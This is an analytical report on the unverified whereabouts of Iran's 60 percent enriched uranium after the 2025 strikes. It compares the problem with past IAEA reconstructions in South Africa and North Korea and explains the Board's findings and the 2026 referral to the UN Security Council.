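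The most important images for the 60 percent uranium show a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Iran had stored UF6 enriched up to 20 percent and up to 60 percent, belonging to four nearby plants, in the tunnels. On 6 February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle activity around the entrance and asked to verify the inventory there as soon as possible. Iran replied the same day that the complex had come under illegal attack and that normal safeguards were untenable.

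The traffic shows that people were working at the entrance, but the lorries could have been removing uranium, bringing in more material, clearing debris or carrying building supplies. From above, a closed lorry carrying UF6 cylinders looks like one carrying tools. The agency likewise said that, without access, it could not confirm the nature and purpose of the activity it saw at Natanz and Fordow.

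A satellite that photographs the tunnel entrance once a day would also miss a lorry that arrives after one pass and leaves before the next. Since the whole stock would fit on a few lorries, Iran could have moved it in one night without creating the regular traffic that the agency saw. The presence or absence of vehicles in the images is therefore weak evidence of whether the uranium was moved.

Images are more useful when they show an obstacle that would take a long time to remove. If soil blocked an entrance in every picture for three months, and clearing it would take a week with heavy machines, then probably no vehicle used that entrance in those months. The soil would work like a crude seal, but only for that entrance and that period, and it would not establish what was behind it to begin with.

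### Where officials say the uranium is

In March 2026 Grossi said the IAEA believed that a significant amount of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. No inspector had been inside since the strikes, so the belief presumably rests on what the agency knew about storage before June 2025 and on later images of the site. The tunnels are therefore the best place to look first, but the agency is inferring that the uranium probably stayed there. In its formal reports of February and June 2026, the agency said it could give no information on the stock's whereabouts. The two positions are compatible because the agency can reasonably believe the uranium is in the tunnels without having verified it.

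Grossi's statement also leaves open where the rest is. Iran was producing 60 percent material at Fordow and Natanz until just before the strikes, so some of it was probably still there when the plants were bombed.

Iran has said the tunnels were attacked but has not told the IAEA whether they held uranium then or hold any now. In its joint statements to the Board, the United States has not said where the uranium is. In September 2026 it joined Britain, France and Germany in saying that the agency had "lost all visibility" over the stockpile, according to the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

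The Arms Control Association judges it likely that the 60 percent stock survived the June 2025 strikes. This is plausible because the material was compact and Iran had stored at least some of it underground. But "survived" could mean either that the uranium is in intact cylinders behind a collapsed tunnel entrance or that Iran drove it away on 12 June.

### The enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen

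The tunnels may also contain an enrichment plant. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA that it intended to establish the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant and that the agency could examine the design information there. The agency arranged to visit the next day but cancelled when the bombing began. No inspector has been there since. The plant is Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant and the only one for which the IAEA has no verified starting record.

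Reuters reported that diplomats believed the plant was in the tunnel complex, though one senior diplomat said its location remained unknown. In its November 2026 report, the agency wrote that it did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran said in February that the plant had been attacked, but did not say whether it held uranium at the time. The agency then offered to begin by examining the design documents elsewhere, for example at the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. By November, Iran had still not let the agency see them.

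Iran may have had little more than an empty hall in June 2025, since it wrote only that it intended to establish the plant. A possible plant and a store of 60 percent uranium in the same tunnels are still worrying, because if both are there, Iran could enrich the material further without moving it outside, where satellites could detect the transfer. It would still need centrifuges, electricity and people, and satellite images might show some of the supporting work above ground.

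Inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, so they cannot say whether it had spare centrifuges. This gap in their knowledge is more dangerous now that they have also lost track of the uranium, because a few advanced cascades would be enough to enrich the 60 percent material further.

### Buried, moved, damaged or processed?

The uranium may be buried where Iran stored it, or Iran may have moved it. The strikes may have damaged the cylinders, or Iran may have processed the contents into something else. Different possibilities may apply to different parts of the stock. The table lists observations that would help to distinguish between them.

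| Possibility | Expected findings on site | Why images alone cannot settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Buried intact | Cylinders with their original numbers and seals, and contents that match earlier measurements | A blocked tunnel looks the same if Iran emptied it beforehand |
| Moved | A store with empty places and too little uranium residue to explain them; the same cylinders elsewhere | Lorries may carry debris or supplies |
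| Damaged | Broken cylinders and uranium deposits on nearby surfaces | A damaged roof or entrance does not show the state of the cylinders |
| Processed | Emptied cylinders, more highly enriched uranium, uranium metal or unexplained leftovers | The work could take place underground or in an ordinary building |

Inspectors would be in the best position if the cylinders were buried intact. Where a seal had held, they could rely on the earlier measurement and would know that the uranium inside was the original material. They could still measure how much uranium was in a cylinder whose seal had broken, perhaps in the bombing, but they would have less evidence that it had been there all along.

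If Iran moved the cylinders and they are still sealed, inspectors could also recover most of what they need once they found the cylinders. Iran could show inspectors the location at any time. Without Iran's help, inspectors who found a store empty would learn only that they had to look elsewhere, and 650 kg of UF6 could be almost anywhere in the country.

Damage to the cylinders would leave a more lasting uncertainty. UF6 is solid at room temperature and reacts with moisture in the air, so uranium from a broken cylinder would tend to remain nearby as contaminated dust and deposits. Inspectors could detect it easily but would struggle to measure how much there was. If the entire stock had ended up as waste and inspectors measured it with the 25 percent uncertainty that the IAEA expects for waste storage, the result would be 440.9 kg give or take 110 kg, a margin of more than two and a half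 significant quantities. A claim that bombs destroyed part of the stock could therefore be hard to disprove.

Further enrichment would leave a different kind of trace, the leftover uranium. If Iran enriched the whole stock from 60 to 90 percent and the leftovers still contained 20 percent uranium-235, it would end up with about 252 kg at 90 percent and 189 kg of leftovers. Iran had 184.1 kg of uranium enriched up to 20 percent before the strikes, so finding about twice that amount would give inspectors good reason to suspect further enrichment. They would not find this evidence if Iran hid the leftovers along with the 90 percent uranium.

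Iran would also need equipment to turn the uranium into metal. According to the IAEA, the 2025 strikes damaged the uranium metal production area at the Isfahan conversion plant, so Iran would have had to repair it or use another site.

Dust samples could help, but a few particles enriched above 60 percent would not prove that Iran had processed the stock, because inspectors found such particles at Fordow in 2023 and accepted Iran's explanation. Particles near 90 percent in an undeclared building would be much stronger evidence, though inspectors would still have to find out how much uranium had passed through the building.

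## Can a missing history be reconstructed later?

In the early 1990s, inspectors reconstructed about 15 years of unmonitored uranium enrichment in South Africa. In North Korea in 1994, it took only weeks for them to lose the chance to check eight years of a reactor's operation, even though their cameras were running. The two cases differed mainly in what evidence survived and whether the state let inspectors use it. Inspectors will face the same problems of surviving evidence and state cooperation in Iran if they return to the bombed sites and try to establish a new baseline.

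### South Africa's unmonitored plant

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and dismantled them before its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in September 1991. The following month it gave the IAEA an initial report, the list of nuclear material that every state submits under such an agreement. The report included hundreds of kilograms of HEU, much of it from the weapons, but South Africa did not say where the HEU had come from.

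Inspectors could weigh and sample this material to test whether the list was correct. The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, also asked whether the list was complete. All the HEU that South Africa had made came from one pilot plant near Pretoria. The plant produced HEU, with interruptions, from January 1978 to November 1989 and was not under safeguards during that time. If it had made more than South Africa declared, the undeclared HEU could have been stored anywhere.

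The obvious check was a balance of uranium-235. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium, which is 0.711 percent uranium-235, into an enriched product and depleted uranium, known as tails. Whatever uranium-235 the tails have lost must have gone into the product:

uranium-235 moved into product = mass of tails × (0.711% − enrichment of tails)

Cochran (1994) calculated this balance in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, using figures from South African officials and other sources. The plant left about 370,600 kg of tails with an average enrichment of 0.456 percent, so up to 945 kg of uranium-235 had gone into enriched uranium of all kinds.

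However, the plant's managers had seen little value in the tails and had not measured them accurately. The tails sat in about 600 cylinders, typically in five or six layers, and their enrichment varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent over the years. Cochran gives the standard deviation of the average as 0.071 percentage points, or 263 kg of uranium-235 in 370,600 kg of tails. At two standard deviations, the uncertainty was 526 kg, or 21 significant quantities.

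The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the balance but gave no figure. South African officials said publicly that the 526 kg uncertainty was over five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran inferred from this that the declared HEU fell short of the balance by at most 105 kg of uranium-235, and probably by at least 88 kg. The lower figure is close to a guess, because it assumes that officials would have said "over six times" if that had been true. A shortfall of about 100 kg would be four significant quantities, but the balance was too imprecise to show whether anything was missing.

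If inspectors had measured the average enrichment of the tails to within 0.5 percent of its value, the standard deviation would have fallen from 263 kg to about 8 kg. But they would have needed representative samples from hundreds of layered cylinders, and would still have had to allow for uranium lost inside the plant.

### Rebuilding production from the plant's records

Inspectors instead estimated how much HEU the plant could have produced, given how it had actually run. South Africa at first offered only the plant's operating records, which the IAEA team considered insufficient. It then agreed to supply accounting records, data on electricity use since 1980, details of imports, and the operator's past figures for material unaccounted for. The team disregarded those figures because they were too uncertain.

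The safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many of the plant's records went back to the mid-1970s. The IAEA wrote that "fortunately" nobody had destroyed them. The team compared registers of feed and product with transfers to other facilities, electricity consumption, and logs of which parts of the plant were working. These sources should agree with one another. For example, if the plant stood idle for a month according to a log, the electricity records should show a drop.

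A specialist who made the estimate describes the work in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations with former inspectors recorded by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The specialist estimated the plant's output before learning how much South Africa had declared. This made the estimate a fairer test, because someone who knows the expected answer may stop looking for errors once they reach it.

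The team also had to consider whether the records were forged. South Africa would not let the documents leave the country but allowed inspectors to take small samples. PNNL reports that agencies from several countries, including the FBI, analysed the samples and all arrived at the correct dates. The specialist already trusted the records because their writers had individual habits that would have been very hard to fake over 15 years.

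The plant's former staff were just as important. The process mixed uranium hexafluoride with another gas, and chemical reactions in the mixture had consumed some of the uranium and reduced the plant's output. An outsider could easily have mistaken these losses for missing material. Staff who had worked on the problem explained it and supplied technical reports written while the plant was running. The specialist said the team would have had "no chance" without this cooperation.

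By September 1993 the team had examined many thousands of records. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that a closer look at particular periods of operation had substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The report called it reasonable to conclude that the plant's products were consistent with its feed, and that the amount of HEU it could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. An audit of transfers also showed that all the HEU supplied to the weapons programme had been returned.

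This was a strong result for a plant that nobody had monitored, but weaker than a measurement. The IAEA did not publish the remaining discrepancy or the margin of error of its capacity estimate, so outsiders cannot tell how many kilograms could have gone undetected. Its conclusion rests on several imperfect checks that agreed with each other.

### What inspectors could not rebuild in South Africa

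In 1992, before South Africa disclosed its weapons programme, inspectors visited an air force range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. They saw a metal building with a large concrete ramp on the floor, which their hosts described as a store and workshop. They took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear explosive tests there. No test had taken place, but the following year the IAEA reported that South Africa had drilled two shafts at the site in the 1970s for underground tests and then abandoned them. The inspectors learned what the site was for only when South Africa told them.

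South Africa had destroyed most of the documents about its weapons by 23 March 1993, the day before its president announced that the programme had existed. Inspectors could still compare some surviving weapon parts with serial numbers in the logbooks that recorded how each device was built. But nobody had kept records of how the first device's non-nuclear parts were dismantled, or of how much natural and depleted uranium went to the weapons programme.

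Kelley (2023), who was the weapons engineer on the inspection team, gives six lessons for future cases in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. The first is not to destroy evidence before inspectors can analyse it thoroughly. But records that help inspectors verify a weapons programme can also help someone restart it. The IAEA team itself recommended keeping the remaining archive for three months in case of further questions and then destroying it.

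The IAEA did not preserve its own records of the work well either. According to Kelley, it lost the files on day-to-day operations in South Africa in the late 1990s, and when some of them turned up in 2008, staff shredded them. The conclusions survive in published reports, but the investigation would now be hard to repeat.

South Africa granted every visit that inspectors requested, including to places outside the weapons programme, but it did not let them investigate foreign suppliers or military delivery systems. The limit on suppliers affected the uranium accounts, because South Africa withheld shipping documents for some imported uranium. Kelley believes the limits did not prevent a resolution.

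Even with this cooperation, the work took a long time. By September 1993 the IAEA had carried out 22 inspection missions, and it had only begun to investigate a similar discrepancy at a second plant, which made low enriched uranium. The IAEA first concluded in 2010 that all nuclear material in South Africa remained in peaceful activities, and analysis of some HEU waste continued until 2012. One problem was that thousands of waste drums stood on a hill inhabited by cobras and pythons, and inspectors struggled to take a random sample.

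### The North Korean reactor core

North Korea's small reactor at Yongbyon started up in 1986. Plutonium builds up in its natural uranium fuel, and the operator can extract that plutonium chemically. A shutdown of 70 to 100 days in 1989 led to suspicion that North Korea had secretly replaced some or all of the fuel and extracted plutonium from it. When North Korea began unloading the reactor in May 1994, the fuel inside was the best available evidence of what had happened.

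The reactor's fuel could reveal the missing history because uranium changes as it absorbs neutrons. The longer a fuel rod spends in the reactor, the more fission products it accumulates, and inspectors can measure their radiation. But neutrons are not spread evenly through the core, so the amount also depends on the rod's position.

Suppose a rod near the centre of the reactor receives twice as many neutrons a year as one near the edge. An edge rod that has spent eight years in the reactor will then give about the same reading as a central rod that has spent four. Inspectors therefore need to know the rod's position to interpret the reading. An edge position would support North Korea's account that the original fuel had stayed in place, while a central position would suggest that someone replaced the fuel after 1989.

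The IAEA therefore wanted to select certain rods as they came out, keep them apart and secure them for later measurement. North Korea refused. It had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and then suspended the withdrawal. It argued that this gave it a "unique status" under which it had to allow continued monitoring but not new inspections, and it counted selecting rods as an inspection.

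North Korea described its alternative in a document reproduced in the IAEA's *Communications Dated 27 and 28 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). Operators put 40 rods from four channels into each basket and recorded which channels they came from and where the basket went. North Korea said inspectors could later work out each rod's original position by measuring gamma rays at both ends of every rod and comparing the readings with the calculated neutron distribution.

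This proposal had a serious weakness because North Korea wanted inspectors to work out the rods' positions from radiation readings that they could not interpret without already knowing the positions. If someone had replaced part of the core, the rods would not match the calculation as expected, and inspectors could assign them to the wrong places. The operators' records might have resolved some of this confusion, but they came from the party whose account inspectors were trying to check.

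On 30 May 1994, the UN Security Council noted the IAEA's assessment that it would lose its chance to select and secure rods "within days" if unloading continued at the same rate (UN Security Council, 1994). North Korea continued, and by 22 June it had removed all the used fuel without letting the IAEA independently verify where the rods had been, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1994).

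The IAEA reported that any future measurement of the fuel would have "no practical value". In a letter circulated by the UN Security Council, North Korea quoted and rejected this conclusion, saying that experiments had proved its method. Its claim is hard to assess because it ran the experiments itself. "No practical value" may have been too strong, since measurements could at least have shown whether the fuel was broadly the right age. But the independent link between each rod and its position was gone, and more accurate measurements could not restore it.

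Throughout the unloading, the IAEA had two cameras in the reactor hall, two more in the storage building, and detectors that counted the rods as they left. North Korea said inspectors were also present and confirmed that nobody diverted fuel during the operation. The IAEA therefore had a good record of where the fuel went from then on, but inspectors lost evidence about earlier years, which no camera had recorded and which existed only in how the rods were arranged in the core.

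A different instrument might have preserved that evidence. A running reactor emits antineutrinos, and their number and energy change as the fuel ages. Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2015), in *Antineutrino Reactor Safeguards*, calculated what antineutrino detectors, which nobody had installed at Yongbyon, could have revealed under the access the IAEA actually had. They found that two independent methods would have given strong evidence of a second core if there had been one.

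Uncertainty about whether North Korea unloaded a full reactor core in 1989 still affects estimates of its plutonium stock. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, estimate the 2020 stock at 40.4 ± 8.0 kg if no fuel left the reactor before 1994. If North Korea also unloaded a full core in 1989, the estimate rises to 45.7 ± 9.5 kg. The difference of about 5 kg is roughly what they assume North Korea used in a single plutonium test.

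### Nuclear archaeology

Nuclear archaeology is the inference of past production from its physical traces. The best-developed method uses graphite, which forms the core structure of some reactors, including the one at Yongbyon. The fuel is replaced, but the graphite normally stays for the reactor's whole life and absorbs neutrons throughout.

Reactor graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron. Neutrons convert some isotopes of these elements faster than others, so the proportions change as the reactor runs. Inspectors rarely know how much boron a block originally contained, but they know the natural ratio of boron's two isotopes. They can estimate the total number of neutrons that passed through that part of the graphite by measuring how far the ratio has shifted. They then combine the estimates from several positions with a computer model of the reactor to calculate how much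 plutonium it made.

An element is suitable only if both isotopes are stable or very long-lived. Otherwise the ratio would change through radioactive decay as well as neutron exposure. Reactions in other elements must not produce significant amounts of either isotope, and neither can be a gas that could leak out.

The accuracy of the method depends on how strongly the chosen ratio responds to neutrons. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt express this as a sensitivity factor, the percentage change in the ratio for a 1 percent change in total neutron exposure:

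relative error in exposure = relative error in ratio ÷ sensitivity factor

If a laboratory measures a ratio to 1 percent and the sensitivity factor is 2, the error in the exposure is 0.5 percent. If the factor is 0.2, the same measurement gives an error of 5 percent. The factor changes over a reactor's life, so a ratio that works well for a short history may be useless for a long one. Errors in the reactor model and the nuclear data add further uncertainty.

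Researchers have demonstrated the method on graphite from a British power reactor at Trawsfynydd, but nobody has applied it to samples from Yongbyon. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt estimate that the Yongbyon reactor had produced 77.0 kg of plutonium by 2020, give or take 9.9 kg, based on assumptions about how it ran. They assumed a power of 20 megawatts for 70 percent of the time for the lower end and 25 megawatts for 80 percent of the time for the upper end. The 13 percent margin therefore reflects uncertainty about the reactor's history, which graphite samples could reduce.

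The graphite may also still contain evidence about the fuel question of 1994. If North Korea declared how long each load of fuel had spent in the reactor, the total should match the graphite's exposure. A higher exposure would suggest an undeclared load. But the reactor has run several times since 1994, and the graphite's exposure is cumulative, so it could not show which year the extra fuel was in the reactor.

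Other traces can help at other kinds of plant.

| Trace | What it can help to estimate | What has to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor graphite | Lifetime neutron exposure and plutonium production | Graphite at known positions, before anyone dismantles the core |
| Enrichment tails | Uranium-235 that went into enriched product | The full stock of tails, in cylinders that inspectors can sample |
| Reprocessing waste | How a reactor ran before its fuel was dissolved | Waste that inspectors can link to particular fuel |

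The South African balance shows how badly the tails method can perform when the tails are poorly measured. The method is still the most relevant of the three for Iran, where the open questions concern uranium and centrifuges. However, none of the three can count centrifuges, because building one leaves no nuclear trace.

### A new baseline in Iran

Inspectors in Iran would start with one large advantage over those in South Africa. They had measured almost all of the declared uranium enriched to 60 percent before the strikes of June 2025, so they know what total to look for. They have had no comparable figure for centrifuges since February 2021.

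#### The special report

Reconstruction would begin with a written account from Iran. Article 68 of its safeguards agreement requires a special report "without delay" when nuclear material may have been lost, or when containment has unexpectedly changed enough that someone could have removed material. The bombing of a store of enriched uranium meets that condition. Grossi first asked for such reports in August 2025, and the IAEA again requested an account of the material in November 2025 and twice in early 2026.

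To be useful, the report would have to list each cylinder's number, contents, location on 13 June 2025 and any later movement. Inspectors would not have to believe the report, because they could check its specific claims against what they found. If Iran stated that a cylinder was in a certain tunnel and inspectors found it in a warehouse, they would know the statement was false. Without a declaration, finding the cylinder in the warehouse would not contradict anything Iran had said.

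Iran may not know everything itself. If rubble has blocked a store since the strikes, Iran could honestly report only what was inside before them and that nobody has checked since. The report is therefore a starting point for physical verification and cannot replace it.

#### Updated design information

Inspectors also need to know what the sites now look like. The IAEA has asked Iran for updated design information questionnaires, the forms on which operators describe a facility's layout, equipment and flows of material. For a bombed enrichment plant, the form would have to show which halls still stand, which pipes and vessels might contain uranium, and what Iran has rebuilt. For the new plant at Isfahan, inspectors have no earlier description to compare with whatever Iran submits.

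Drawings cannot show what is behind a collapsed wall, and inspectors have to confirm them on site. New facilities may also exist that do not appear in any drawing. Iran no longer applies modified Code 3.1, which requires early notice of new facilities. According to the IAEA, Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply this rule.

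#### Safe access to damaged and buried sites

Clearing a tunnel or entering a damaged hall is dangerous even if everyone cooperates. Leaking uranium hexafluoride produces hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas, and the structures may be unstable. Engineers would have to make each site safe, ideally with inspectors watching, since a clearance team could also remove cylinders.

The IAEA has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account, provided that the arrangements respect the safeguards agreement. In theory it can also demand a special inspection, but Kelley argues that it has forfeited this power by hardly ever using it, and counts only Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993 as exceptions. Kelley also concludes that inspectors struggle to recover rights they have given away. That is a reason for caution about any deal that requires inspectors to negotiate access to damaged sites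 case by case.

It is uncertain how long this stage would take, and the delay would be harmful because inspectors cannot tell whether cylinders missing from one place are in another until they have been inside every relevant tunnel and hall.

#### Identifying, weighing and sampling the cylinders

Inspectors would next match each recovered cylinder to their earlier records by its number, markings and seal. Fire or falling rock may have made some of these unreadable, in which case inspectors could only measure the contents.

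If the cylinders are intact, the comparison with earlier records could be very accurate. Suppose inspectors recover all 440.9 kg and both the old and the new measurements are good to 0.5 percent, with independent errors. Each measurement then has an uncertainty of 2.2 kg, and the difference between them has an uncertainty of about 3.1 kg of uranium, which contains 1.9 kg of uranium-235. Twice that, or two standard deviations, is less than a sixth of a significant quantity. This is a best case, because inspectors had never verified about 8 kg of the stock.

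Samples would also show whether the enrichment still matches the earlier records. A cylinder of the right weight with uranium at 55 percent instead of 60 would suggest that someone had diluted or replaced the contents.

#### Estimating what the strikes destroyed

Iran may say that some of the uranium no longer exists in measurable form. Inspectors would then have to estimate how much is in broken cylinders, rubble and contaminated soil. This kind of work can continue for years after the main accounts are settled, as it did with the waste drums in South Africa.

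The larger the claimed loss, the less conclusive measuring the debris would be. At the 25 percent uncertainty expected for waste, measurement would leave little doubt about a small loss, but for a claimed loss of 83 kg, the uncertainty at two standard deviations would reach one significant quantity. Above that level, measuring the debris could not by itself rule out that Iran had taken enough material for a weapon. Material scattered by an explosion may well be harder to measure than waste stored in drums, so the threshold could be lower.

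Inspectors could rely less on the debris by counting the remains of cylinders. If Iran claims that ten cylinders burst and inspectors find the valves and numbered plates of ten, the claim becomes more credible, although someone could have emptied the cylinders before they burst.

#### Auditing the operating records

An audit of declared enriched uranium would concentrate on the period since June 2025, because inspectors had regularly measured the stock until then. An audit of ore concentrate would have to go back to February 2021. Inspectors would want the same kinds of evidence as in South Africa: feed and withdrawal registers, electricity use, maintenance logs and transfers between sites. If Iran says a plant has not run since the strikes, the plant's power consumption should support that.

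Some of these records were presumably in buildings that the strikes hit. Inspectors would also have to test whether the surviving records are genuine. Ink dating is of little use for digital files, and a short history is easier to fabricate than South Africa's 15 years of handwritten entries.

Even a perfect audit would cover only what Iran has declared. In May 2025, before the strikes, the IAEA reported unresolved questions about undeclared nuclear material and past activities at undeclared locations. The agency says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material or activities unless Iran resumes applying the Additional Protocol.

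#### Testing a centrifuge declaration

Iran's centrifuge declaration would probably be the weakest part of the baseline. Iran would have to state how many rotor tubes, bellows and complete machines it had made since February 2021, and where they went. Inspectors could compare this with serial numbers, reject rates, purchases of carbon fibre and special steel, and the working hours of the machines that make the parts.

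Suppose purchase records show enough carbon fibre for 6,000 rotor tubes, while Iran declares 4,500 finished tubes and 500 rejects. Inspectors could ask to see the unused fibre or the other 1,000 tubes. But the check works only if they know about all the fibre, including earlier stocks and secret purchases. Iran has used covert suppliers to get around sanctions and would have reason to protect them, as South Africa did.

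The strikes have made counting harder too. If inspectors examining the wreckage could not account for 2 percent of the 20,000 or more installed centrifuges, at least 400 machines would be in doubt, enough for two full-sized cascades. Iran could claim that the missing machines had been destroyed, and inspectors would struggle to disprove it.

Reconstruction would give a range for the number of machines, based on several kinds of evidence. Inspectors could narrow that range and count every machine they saw from then on, but a single hidden purchase of fibre could still mean the upper limit was too low.

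#### How long would it take?

The IAEA's February 2026 report gives no timetable for a new baseline and no estimate of its accuracy. The only duration in the August 2025 exchanges was the one month Iran proposed for its own report on the damaged sites.

South Africa offers a rough guide to how long reconstruction might take in Iran. The IAEA needed 22 months from the initial report to reach its main conclusion about South Africa's HEU, even though the enrichment plant had already closed and its owner granted every visit. Verifying intact cylinders in Iran could go much faster, because weighing and sampling them is routine. Reconstructing centrifuge production could easily take longer than the South African case, because inspectors would be looking for thousands of small, movable objects instead of the output of one plant.

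### When reconstruction has worked

South Africa had everything that a reconstruction needs: uranium that inspectors could measure, long and detailed records, free access, and a government that wanted to be believed. The records were useful because former staff could explain them, and the government's openness was credible because inspectors could check its statements against the uranium and the plant.

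In early May 1994, the physical evidence in North Korea was still in place, but North Korea would not accept that inspectors had a right to collect it in a usable form. North Korea's own records could not make up for this, because inspectors had no independent evidence to check them against.

Iraq shows that inspectors can sometimes reconstruct a nuclear programme's history without the government's cooperation. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, interview anyone and seize documents. Iraq resisted and deceived them for years. According to Kelley, a large standing team nevertheless documented that Iraq's former nuclear weapons programme had been completely destroyed in the early 1990s. This access followed a military defeat, and few governments would accept it otherwise.

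By 2003 Iraq was cooperating extensively in the hope of delaying another invasion, and inspectors thoroughly documented that it had no nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway. Another lesson Kelley lists is that other governments may not accept a history even when inspectors have reconstructed it correctly.

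## What may be concluded from a gap?

Until inspectors can reconstruct what happened to Iran's enriched uranium, governments have to interpret the missing record. They could conclude that inspectors have found diversion, that inspectors cannot rule it out, or that Iran has broken its duty to report on the material or give access to it. These conclusions are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

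Suppose a state keeps 100 kg of uranium in a store and a flood cuts off the road for two months. The state has broken no duty, but inspectors cannot rule out that uranium was diverted during those months. If the state keeps inspectors out after the road reopens, it breaks its duty to give them access, even if all the uranium is still there. Inspectors can conclude that uranium was diverted only if they get in, measure only 60 kg, and rule out accidents and accounting errors as the cause of the shortfall.

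| Conclusion | What someone has to establish | Who has reached it about Iran's uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found diversion | Iran removed material from peaceful activities | Neither the IAEA nor its Board |
| Inspectors cannot exclude diversion | The evidence is too incomplete to confirm that all the material is in peaceful use | The Board in June 2025 and June 2026, and the IAEA in 2026 |
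| Iran broke its duty | Iran had an obligation and failed to meet it without a valid excuse | The Board in June 2025, reaffirmed in 2026 |

### Article 19

The IAEA's Board of Governors can act against Iran merely because inspectors cannot exclude diversion. Article 19 of *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) lets the Board report Iran to the UN Security Council if it judges that inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. The Board does not have to show that any uranium is missing, so an Article 19 finding is compatible with either a 1 percent or a 90 percent chance of diversion.

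Article 19 requires the Board to take account of how much assurance the safeguards already applied provide, and to give Iran "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. Iran cannot challenge an Article 19 finding before the arbitrators who settle other disputes under the agreement, because Article 22 excludes such findings.

Non-compliance is a separate finding, which the Board makes under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the agency's founding treaty. The United States, Britain, France and Germany argue in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the Board must report non-compliance. Under Article 19, reporting is optional.

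### What the Board found on 12 June 2025

In a resolution the IAEA published on 12 June 2025, its Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance. It made the Article 19 finding in a separate paragraph. It also found that the agency's inability to give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions for the Security Council, but it postponed deciding when to report. The Board did not find that Iran had diverted material.

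Israel began bombing the next day, so these findings cannot be based on the loss of access that followed. Inspectors still had recent measurements of the 60 percent stock. The Board was concerned with much older material at three undeclared locations, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The IAEA had concluded that these locations were part of an undeclared programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. It could not determine whether Iran had used up the nuclear material from them, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside safeguards. It had the same doubt about some uranium from metal production experiments between 1995 and 2000.

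### What the IAEA has concluded since the strikes

After the strikes, the uncertainty extended to material that Iran had declared and inspectors had measured. On 29 January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that, without access and reports, it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. It then said in its annual safeguards report for 2025 that it was "unable to draw a conclusion" about the declared material it could not verify, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium.

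The Board quoted that statement in a resolution of 10 June 2026, published by the IAEA, which passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. The resolution repeated the Article 19 finding and criticised Iran for withholding information and access over the previous year. Since then, the finding has covered uncertainty about both what became of the old undeclared material and what has happened to the declared stock since June 2025.

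The IAEA has also warned that the longer it cannot verify Iran's declared stock, the greater the risk that it cannot give assurance about it. The warning concerns the age of the evidence, not Iran's actions.

### The referral of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In the text quoted in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026), the Board asked the director general to report the new resolution and earlier ones to all IAEA members and "to the Security Council and the General Assembly of the United Nations". It specifically mentioned those of June 2025 and June 2026.

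The new resolution reaffirmed the finding of non-compliance and expressed concern about the missing information and access, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The Board called on Iran to take the steps that would let the director general establish that nobody had diverted safeguarded material. The Board would have had no reason to ask for this if it had found diversion.

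Press accounts differ on why Iran was reported to the UN Security Council. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the referral to Iran's failure to cooperate with the investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates the non-compliance finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to grant access after the strikes. The resolutions support the first account, because the finding dates from June 2025. The refusal of access was an additional complaint, and probably the reason the Board stopped waiting and referred Iran to the Council.

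The four Western sponsors said the resolution had "one narrow purpose", which was to fulfil a reporting duty that the Board had put off at five meetings to give Iran time. The European Union also called the referral a procedural step in *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. The EU cited concerns about "possible diversion", and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

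Twenty-three members voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. Russia and China said in a joint statement with Iran that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risks politicising a technical matter. A senior Russian diplomat later called the resolution "disgraceful", according to Press TV's *Russia slams IAEA board’s ‘disgraceful’ resolution against Iran* (2026).

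The referral imposes no sanctions, and Russia and China can veto any new ones. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to halt some nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. The JCPOA suspended those measures. The Western powers say the measures have been back in force since September 2025, while Iran considers their return void. Whether Iran is legally bound to stop enriching uranium depends on that dispute, but it must accept inspections either way because the safeguards agreement requires them.

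### Can Iran suspend safeguards?

Iran's explanation has shifted. In July 2025 it passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In February 2026 it said the attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable." By September, its ambassador was saying that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended" its obligations but was unable to perform them.

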